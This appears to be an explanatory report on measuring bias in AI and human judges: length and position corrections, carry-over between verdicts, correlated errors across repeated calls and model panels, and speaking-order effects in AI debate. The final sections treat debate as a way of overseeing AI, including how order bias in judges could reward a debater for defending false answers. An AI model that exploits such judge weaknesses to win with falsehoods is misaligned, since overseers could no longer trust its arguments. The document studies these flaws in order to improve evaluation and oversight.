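The first five judges gained between 20 and 32 percentage points. Only the gains for Llama and Qwen were statistically significant on their own, because the other three judges saw just three to five sets of answers each. The correction slightly hurt Claude Haiku 4.5, which had a mild preference for short answers.

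The frontier judges gained nothing because they had already found all five correct answers. They may still be biased towards elaborate answers. The false statements about the Moon were presumably easy for them to recognise, and a small bias might matter where the better answer is harder to identify. The samples were also small, with only one set of answers each for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

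Balanced orders can produce a good ranking even when the judge has a strong position bias. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, has a b of 1.42, so it would pick the first of two equal answers about 81% of the time. When it judged every pair in both orders, it still put all five correct answers at the top.

The correction worked on the Moon answers because the experimenters had made elaboration almost independent of quality. On real summaries from SummEval, where people tended to rate longer summaries higher, correcting for length reduced the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%. In simulations, the correction helped steadily less as the correlation between quality and elaboration rose. It began to do harm at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending mainly on the strength of the bias and the number of answers.

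Trusted labels can supply information that the judge's verdicts lack. LLMBar includes pairs in which the worse answer is deliberately more attractive. On one such subset, Xu and colleagues used human labels to fit a correction for length and formatting. GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the labels rose from 58% to 86% on pairs left out of the fit. On ordinary pairs, where length was not misleading, agreement went from 94% to 93%.

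Fewer labels are enough to decide whether to use the correction. Xu and colleagues propose using it only if the corrected ranking agrees with the trusted labels at least as well as the uncorrected one does. Where length was a legitimate sign of quality, this rule never turned the correction on with ten or more labels, in 6,000 trials for each number of labels. Because those trials reused 60 sets of answers, the true error rate could still be as high as 6%. The rule also missed many cases where the correction would have helped, turning it on only 34% of the time with ten labels and 59% with forty.

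## Whether a judge's verdicts are independent of each other

Estimates of a win rate's precision usually assume that the verdicts are independent. This can mean that there is no *carry-over*, the influence of a judge's earlier tasks or verdicts on later ones, so each verdict depends only on the present task and the order of its candidates. It can also mean that verdicts have separate errors, so a mistake in one is no reason to expect the same mistake in another, and averaging several verdicts reduces the error.

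An AI judge can repeat its errors even without carry-over, the influence of earlier comparisons on later ones. If each comparison goes to the model in a new prompt, the model has no record of earlier ones. But a judge that mistakes a confident tone for accuracy will probably do so in each of ten separate calls, and averaging the verdicts won't correct the error. Shuffling the candidates does not guarantee that verdicts are free of carry-over or that their errors are independent.

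### Carry-over in human raters

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested whether people's answers in small paid online tasks were influenced by their previous answers. They predicted each answer from the correct answer and the same person's previous answer. If people judged every item independently, the previous answer would not improve the prediction.

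In one task, workers read about two events and said which happened first. Among workers who did not repeat one answer throughout, giving an answer lowered the odds of giving it again on the next item by about 40%. In a task about whether one sentence followed from another, the drop was about 17%. Workers may have contrasted each item with the last one, or expected the two answers to balance out over a short run.

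Scores for machine translations showed the opposite effect, with a translation scoring higher after a good one than after a bad one. Each worker rated 100 translations in a row. Averaging the scores of 15 workers only reduced the difference from 0.18 to 0.12 standard deviations, because all of them saw the translations in the same order. Among careful workers, the effect shrank by about two thirds between the first and last third of the session, probably because they had settled on how to use the scale.

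A rater's standards can also drift over a session. *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024) analysed labels that 908 people gave to tweets in batches of 50. The last tweet in a batch was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled hateful, and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled offensive. Beck and colleagues suspect fatigue or boredom, but they could not test this because everyone who labelled a batch saw it in the same order.

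Fatigue does not seem to explain every shortcut people take. *Cascading Biases* (2022) measured shortcuts among crowd workers, such as picking the first option or hurrying. The tendency to pick the first option had a correlation of only 0.02 with how many tasks the person had already done, so at least in that study, people did not pick it more as they went on.

*Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) has the cleanest design. In it, 240 people scored five items, with two people assigned to each of the 120 possible orders. The two weakest items scored higher when they came early, and the best item scored somewhat higher when it came late. People apparently avoided extreme scores until they had seen more of the items.

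### What shuffling the tasks adds

Shuffling the candidates within each pair protects against some of the carry-over from one verdict to the next. A rater who has clicked left four times may feel that the right-hand answer is due, or may have learned to click left because the better answer was often there. If each pair's order is randomised separately, either tendency is as likely to help X as Y. Both act like a position bias whose strength changes from task to task.

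Shuffling X and Y does not remove carry-over that depends on content, because it does not change which task came before. Suppose X is long, Y is short, and the previous task contained a very long answer. A rater who is tired of reading may favour Y on whichever side it appears.

The remedy, which Mathur and colleagues recommend, is to shuffle the tasks as well, separately for each rater. Every other task is then equally likely to come just before a given task, and the influence of earlier tasks varies from rater to rater instead of pushing everyone the same way. One random order shared by all raters is not enough, because its effects don't average out as raters are added. Li and Ding make the same point about AI judges that see many items in one prompt.

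Showing each rater the items in a different order makes raters disagree more. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), each annotator saw the texts in a different random order. One annotator reported giving lower subjectivity scores after a run of very subjective texts, and the researchers think such effects explain part of the disagreement between annotators. A shared order could have hidden the problem by distorting everyone's scores in the same way.

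Shuffling spreads carry-over evenly but does not remove it, so the carry-over can still distort the result. Medical researchers know this from crossover trials, in which each patient receives two treatments in random order. Suppose a drug improves a symptom score by 10 points, and 4 of those points last into the next period. Patients who take the drug first show a difference of only 6 points, because the leftover effect also improves their score on the placebo, while patients who take the placebo first show the full 10. The average is 8 instead of 10, and a larger trial would make that estimate more precise without correcting it.

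Trials therefore often include a washout period, a gap long enough for the first treatment to wear off. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2015) warns against instead testing for carry-over afterwards and dropping the second period if the test finds any, because this biases the estimates. Of the 83 glaucoma trials it reviewed, 41% used a washout, and the reports of another 16% explained why they did not need one.

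A drug's half-life helps researchers decide how long to wait between treatments. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* also describes an "analytic washout", in which treatment continues but the analysis leaves out the early observations. The equivalents for a human rater are a break between tasks or a few filler tasks that don't count. Both take paid time, and the evaluator has no half-life to help decide how much is enough.

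### Fresh contexts for AI judges

A language model responds only to the text in its context, so giving every comparison its own prompt is an easy equivalent of a washout: nothing carries over. Evaluators often put many tasks into one prompt or conversation anyway, so that they pay for the instructions only once.

Li and Ding gave three AI judges the same 30 research proposals 200 times, in a new random order each time, and asked for an accept-or-reject verdict on each proposal in turn. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of the proposals that came after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came after an acceptance.

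A small gap would appear even without carry-over. Each proposal appears only once per batch, so the proposals left after a strong one are slightly weaker on average. With 30 proposals, this can explain at most about 3.4 of the 6.4 points. Li and Ding also fitted a model that accounts for each proposal's quality, and found that an acceptance made another acceptance less likely for all three judges. For Claude Haiku 4.5, each of the previous three verdicts had an effect.

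*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested twelve models on yes-or-no questions about code, online comments and meals, asked either in a new conversation or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier exchanges shifted the probability of an answer by about five percentage points on average. They changed the model's most common answer in 15.3% of cases, though some of those changes were probably due to chance, since each case had at most ten answers. The direction of the shift is unclear because the paper's formula and its description of the results imply opposite directions.

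Fifty earlier questions had about the same effect as five, so splitting a long conversation into shorter ones may not help much. The effect was more than twice as large on questions where the model's answers already varied without any history, which are the close calls where position bias also matters most.

An earlier score left in the prompt can influence a judge's next verdict. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026), eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a supposed earlier score, drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in that condition. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. In further tests, neither written reasoning nor a warning to disregard the earlier score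 reduced the overall effect on scores. A program that retries a failed comparison or asks for a second opinion should therefore leave the first verdict out of the prompt.

Judging several qualities at once carries a similar risk. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) compared a single prompt covering all the criteria with a separate prompt for each. The combined prompt lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings. It made a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B, more likely to mark a criterion as met, but had less effect on the larger GPT-OSS-20B.

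Using a fresh context for each comparison means repeating the instructions, so the amount of added text depends on their length. If the instructions take 500 words and each comparison takes 1,000, then 30 separate prompts contain 45,000 words, about 48% more than the 30,500 in one combined prompt. The difference almost disappears when the instructions are short and the answers are long.

Some tasks need a shared context, as when a grant panel judges each proposal against the others. The evaluator can then reshuffle the items for every batch. A Williams design also balances how often each item comes directly before each other item, but it does not balance influences from two or three items back, like those in Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts.

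### How correlation limits repeated verdicts

Fresh contexts remove carry-over, but the errors of separate calls can still coincide. Suppose an evaluator averages K verdicts, each with variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains K variances of σ² and K(K − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by K² gives

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K

If ρ is 0, the variance is σ²/K, as for independent verdicts. If ρ is 1, it stays at σ² however many calls the evaluator makes. If ρ is between 0 and 1, the variance falls towards a minimum of ρσ² as K increases. The K verdicts are equivalent to K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ) independent ones, which cannot exceed 1/ρ.

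| Correlation ρ | Worth of 3 verdicts | Worth of 9 verdicts | Worth of 25 verdicts | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 25 | none |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Two judges can each be right 90% of the time and still have different values of ρ. Suppose the first has a 10% chance of error on every question, independently on each call. A majority of nine calls to it would be wrong less than 0.1% of the time. If the second is always wrong on the same tenth of the questions and always right on the rest, a majority of nine calls would still be wrong 10% of the time.

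Real judges fall between these extremes. Yagubyan ran each of 29 comparisons 50 times. A single run matched the majority verdict of all 50 in 86.6% of cases. The majority of about three runs matched it 90% of the time, and the majority of 11 runs matched it 95% of the time. On the 15 questions with the least stable verdicts, reaching 90% took 15 runs.

These figures measure how quickly a judge's usual verdict emerges, not how often that verdict is right. The repeats also averaged out some position bias, because the order varied between runs. Yagubyan acknowledges that GPT-4o-mini's apparent preference for the first position could partly reflect a preference for its own answers, since it had written the answers that the study calls A.

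Reducing a judge's randomness makes its verdicts more repeatable but not more informative. When Yagubyan set the temperature to zero, the share of verdicts that differed from the majority fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Switching to an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, and the two judges' majority verdicts agreed on only 22 of the 29 questions. Rerunning one prompt with one judge would not have revealed either problem.

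The order of the candidates can make a judge's verdicts correlated. For the judge who picks X 80% of the time when it comes first and 35% when it comes second, two calls that share one random order have a correlation of 0.21, because the same position helps or hurts X both times. If each call gets its own random order, the correlation is zero. If the second call reverses the first, the correlation is −0.21, and the formula gives the same saving as judging both orders. A program that sends one pair to several judges should vary the order between them, since judges biased toward the same position would otherwise make the same mistakes.

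### Panels of different models

Using several models instead of one often makes errors only slightly more independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Each question had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a verdict as an error if it differed from the most common human label.

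The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.391. By the formula, nine verdicts were equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones, and adding similar judges could never raise that number above about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

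The human labels are a debatable standard on ambiguous questions, where several models may share a reasonable interpretation that only a minority of people hold. But the result was similar on 1,000 pairs from RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers. With the candidates in random order, the nine verdicts were equivalent to 1.99 independent ones.

Choosing judges from different companies helped only slightly in Kohli's panel. The average error correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same developer and 0.39 between models from different developers. The gap was wider in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, where the correlations were 0.53 and 0.34 respectively. Its 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel was still more accurate than any single judge. Adding a new model to a panel helps more than adding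 a new prompt for the same model.

Better models may not be more independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they were more accurate or shared a developer or architecture. Using a different type of system may not make the errors independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a model built for making decisions and found that the language models repeated nearly all of that model's confident errors. The study could not determine whether the cause was shared training data, an overly literal reading of the criteria or disagreement among the human raters.

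People's errors seem to be more independent of each other. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, assuming that the annotators were interchangeable. But individual people are inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of AI answers three days later without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. A human panel needs several people per comparison, which costs far more than extra calls to a model.

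### Error bars that are too narrow

Correlation between verdicts does not bias the expected result of a shuffle. The expected value of an average is the average of the expected values, whether or not the verdicts are correlated. If the order is uniform and independent of the candidates, X's expected win rate is still the order-averaged preference. (Carry-over can change it, because it alters the verdicts themselves.)

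Correlation between verdicts makes the result less precise than it would be with the same number of independent verdicts. Suppose an evaluator judges 100 questions ten times each, and verdicts on the same question have a correlation of 0.8. The 1,000 verdicts give about as much precision as 122 independent ones. For a win rate near 50%, a calculation that ignores the correlation gives a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points, when the correct margin is 8.9. A lead of five points could easily be due to chance, even though it exceeds the smaller margin.

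Even a weak correlation matters when many results share a test item. Temkit had 8,387 measurements but only 63 test items, or about 133 per item. Measurements of the same item had a correlation of 0.066, which was enough to reduce the effective sample size to about 870 independent measurements. The correct error bars are therefore roughly three times as wide as those calculated as if all the measurements were independent.

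The usual correction is to treat each question as one unit, averaging its verdicts and then calculating how much the averages vary between questions. *Clustered standard errors* make the same correction within a statistical model. *MARO* (2026), which evaluates a question-answering system, follows a 2024 recommendation to use them and to compare two systems by their difference on each question. Li and Ding treat each batch as one unit, resampling whole batches because the verdicts within a batch are related. These corrections need no extra calls.

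Narrowing the error bars requires more data, and new answers often help more than further verdicts on old ones. The *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) collected three answers from each model to every question and judged each answer three times. Scores varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much between a model's answers as between repeated judgments of one answer, so the study recommends collecting more answers rather than repeating judgments.

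None of this exposes an error that a judge makes on every question, such as a preference for long answers. Agreement between judges doesn't rule out such an error either. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that error-rate limits calculated from agreement can be wrong when models share their mistakes. A different judge can still reveal some of these errors. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, 12 of 15 expected rankings between pairs of models held in all ten runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 8 held with every judge that evaluated them.

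## Speaking order in AI debates

In a debate, the speaking order can change what the debaters say, unlike in the comparisons described so far, where both outputs already exist when a program chooses their order.

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a method for overseeing AI systems whose answers are too difficult for people to check directly. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which is right. In training, the winning system earns the reward. The method depends on false answers being harder to defend than true ones when an opponent is looking for flaws.

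Debaters often take turns, so the second speaker can read the first speech and reply to it. This rules out the ordinary swap test, because exchanging the speeches of a finished debate would make the opening speech rebut claims that nobody had made yet. Researchers can still choose the first speaker at random, but to see the other order, they have to run the debate again from the start.

### Why the second speaker can have an edge

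*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyses a simplified debate in which the two sides take turns revealing true facts. The judge draws the correct conclusion from those facts but will hear only a limited number of them. Under these rules, speaking second can help a debater and never hurts.

Suppose each side may reveal one of four facts, A, B, C or D. A and B together make the judge 80% confident in a claim, and so do C and D. Any other pair leaves the judge 20% confident. If the claim's defender starts with A, the opponent replies with C, and the judge ends at 20%. If the opponent starts with A, the defender replies with B, and the judge ends at 80%. The second speaker gets the better result whichever fact comes first.

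Kovařík and Carey randomise who speaks first, which gives both debaters the same prospects before the draw. In the example, the judge still ends at either 20% or 80%, depending on who speaks first. These results are 60 points apart, so at least one must be 30 points or more from the correct answer. A large difference between the two orders is therefore a sign that the debate can go badly wrong, but a small one doesn't guarantee accuracy, because both orders could mislead the judge in the same way.

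The second speaker's advantage disappears if the debate is long enough for either side to reveal every fact that matters. The theory also assumes perfect debaters and a judge who weighs evidence perfectly. A real judge might give too much weight to whatever was presented first.

### Human judges and four detective stories

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found a large advantage for the first speaker in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had AI models debate who was guilty in four detective stories, with one side accusing the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each side presented the facts, made its accusation and then answered the other side. Each of 369 people read one debate, but not the original story, and chose the side they believed.

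People were right 63% of the time when the side with the true answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, a difference of 22 points (95% interval about 12 to 32). Most of the debates included rhetorical changes for a separate experiment, but the gap was wider in the debates without them, at 75% against 32% among 72 judges.

It is much less certain that speaking order caused the gap. The true side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, and nobody judged any story in the opposite order, so differences between the stories could also explain the gap. This contradicts Liu and colleagues' statement that their design lets them estimate the effect of position "without confounding", meaning that nothing else differs systematically between the two groups.

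The table gives accuracy by story for the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed. The last two columns give predicted accuracy for each story in the speaking order that nobody saw. One prediction assumes that only the story affects accuracy, and the other assumes that speaking order explains the whole gap between the two pairs of stories, which averaged 69% and 40%.

| Story | True side spoke | Accuracy | Other order, if only the story matters | Other order, if speaking order explains the gap |
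|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our Quarterback Is Missing | First | 72% | 72% | 43% |
| The Diamond Necklace | First | 66% | 66% | 37% |
| The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy | Second | 51% | 51% | 80% |
| The Missing Briefcase | Second | 29% | 29% | 58% |

Both explanations fit the observed results exactly. The story matters to some extent, since accuracy on the last two stories differed by 22 points even though the true side spoke second in both. That difference is as large as the effect attributed to speaking order.

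The reported p-value, below 0.001, was calculated as if the 369 judges were independent. But the researchers assigned speaking order by story, and there were only four stories. If order had no effect, a random choice of which two stories put the true side first would still pick the two with the highest accuracy one time in six.

There is some evidence that the stories alone do not explain the result. Readers of the full stories on the website 5-Minute Mystery had voted on which suspects were guilty. Of the guilty votes for the two suspects in each debate, the real culprit received 84% for the Quarterback story, 53% for the Necklace, 86% for the Leprechaun and 58% for the Briefcase. On average, then, the two stories where the true side spoke second were no harder for these readers than the other two. But the judges had a different task, because they saw only what the debaters chose to tell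 them.

Six AI models also judged the four debates without rhetorical changes, and their results showed the opposite pattern. They were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the true side spoke first and in 8 of 12 when it spoke second. With so few verdicts, the difference could easily be due to chance. An effect of speaking order on people remains plausible, but this experiment cannot measure its size.

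### What randomising within stories would have added

If each story had been shown in both orders, each to a random half of its readers, the comparison would have been between people judging the same story. The difficulty of the Briefcase story, for example, would have lowered accuracy in both halves and cancelled out when the two were compared.

This would not have required more judges. With 369 people, about 46 would have seen each combination of story and order, and the overall difference would have had a margin of error of about 10 points, similar to the published margin. The result would still have applied only to these four stories, so a general conclusion would need more stories.

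Putting the true side first in exactly half of the stories makes the two orders equally common, but it doesn't make the two halves equally difficult. Flipping a coin for each story would not have solved this either. Any difference in difficulty would average out over many stories, but with only four, they would all get the same order one time in eight.

Randomising speaking order within stories normally means generating a new debate for each order, and preferably several, since two debates can differ by chance. Here the existing speeches might have been enough, because the models wrote their accusations without replying to each other and their rebuttals answered a fixed summary of the opposing claim. Swapping the two sides at each stage would probably have left a coherent debate. Since neither model responded to the other's actual speeches, the experiment is closer to a test of display order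 than of the advantage of replying to an opponent.

### The same questions in both speaking orders

Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, generated each discussion again for each speaking order. Three AI agents discussed a multiple-choice question for four rounds, each reading everything said before its turn. The group's answer was decided by a majority of their final answers rather than by a judge. Two agents were copies of a weaker model, and the third was a stronger model that spoke either first or last. The experiment used ten pairings of models and 798 questions.

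Xu and colleagues measured influence on questions where the strong and weak models gave different answers when working alone and the group then chose one of those two answers. The group chose the strong model's answer 79.8% of the time when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. The same questions and models appeared in both orders, so differences between questions cannot explain the 21-point gap.

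Speaking first may not explain the whole difference. When the strong model spoke last, it faced two copies of the same model, which may already have agreed with each other, so part of the difference could come from the pressure of an existing majority. Debates between one strong and one weak agent would remove that pressure, but would need a judge or some other way to settle disagreements.

Accuracy changed much less, from 68.8% with the strong model first to 66.4% with it last. The 21-point change in influence was measured on only about 45% of questions, so it affects roughly 9 questions in every 100, and the strong model was not always right on those. Even with the strong model last, the groups did better than the strong model alone, which was right 62.3% of the time. These results come from agents trying to agree on an answer, so they may not carry over to opponents trying to persuade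 a judge.

Display order can have the opposite effect. Xu and colleagues cite an experiment in which Qian Zhang and colleagues (2026) rearranged viewpoints that agents had written independently and found that the later ones had more influence. Rearranging finished text is therefore a poor substitute for rerunning a debate.

An early advantage can also fade. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent in all six speaking orders. In debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence, all the agents tended to lean right in the early rounds if the Republican spoke first, and left if the Democrat did. By the concluding remarks, it made little difference whether an opinionated or a neutral agent had opened. The study measured the agents' own attitudes, so it doesn't show whether the first speaker's influence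 on a judge reading the transcript would also fade.

### Simultaneous speeches

If debaters write at the same time, neither gets the advantage of replying to the other, but one side may still win more often. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 policy debates among ten AI models. In each of three rounds, neither side could see the other's current speech. A jury of six AI judges, two copies each of three models, gave the Opposition the win in 71.7% of the debates.

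If the 60 debates were independent and each side was equally likely to win, a split that uneven would occur only about once in a thousand times. They were not fully independent, because they covered just six motions. Replying within a round cannot explain the advantage, but the order of the speeches on the page might. The judges' instructions listed the Proposition's speech first in every round, so the Opposition's probably always came second. Another possible cause is that most of the motions proposed a specific change, such as a single carbon market for the G20 countries, which may be harder to defend than the alternative.

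The motions had no correct answers to check the verdicts against, and the jury was unanimous in only 38.3% of debates. Prasad and Nguyen call the Opposition's advantage unexplained and do not rely on the jury for their main findings. Each model argued the two sides about equally often, so the advantage did not systematically favour any model. It still favoured the Opposition's answer to each motion, and assigning the models to sides at random would not have changed that.

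Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, use simultaneous speeches and swap the two speeches within each round, so that each debate exists in both display orders. Both versions make sense because no speech answers another from the same round. They chose simultaneous speeches partly because earlier work had found that turn-taking can bias a judge towards the second speaker. But a debater must wait a round to answer a new claim, and nobody can answer the final speeches.

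Swapping the speeches balances the display order, but it doesn't make a judge more accurate. Carro and colleagues found that human judges chose the correct answer 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards, but weaker AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings. Averaging accuracy over the two display orders could also hide that a judge does well only when the correct argument comes first.

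### What a coin flip secures

If speaking order entirely explained the 63% and 41% from the detective debates, a debater's chance of winning would depend on its answer and speaking position as follows.

| | Speaks first | Speaks second |
|---|---|---|
| Argues for the true answer | 63% | 41% |
| Argues for the false answer | 59% | 37% |

Choosing the first speaker by coin toss gives each side the same chance of the better position. The true answer then wins 52% of the time on average, and the false one 48%. Speaking first raises a side's chance of winning by 22 percentage points, while being right raises it by only 4. The coin toss randomises which side gets the 22-point advantage, but it does not increase the advantage of being right. A system trained on these verdicts would receive nearly as much reward for defending falsehoods as for defending the truth.

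The judges of the detective debates were wrong 59% of the time when the true side spoke second, and holding more debates would not lower that figure. This can be seen only when the results for each speaking order are reported separately, because a judge who was right 52% of the time in either order would have the same average.

Running every debate in both orders and accepting an answer only if it wins twice would help very little. If the two verdicts were independent, the true answer would win both debates 26% of the time and the false answer 22%. The accepted answers would be right about 54% of the time, and more than half the questions would remain undecided.
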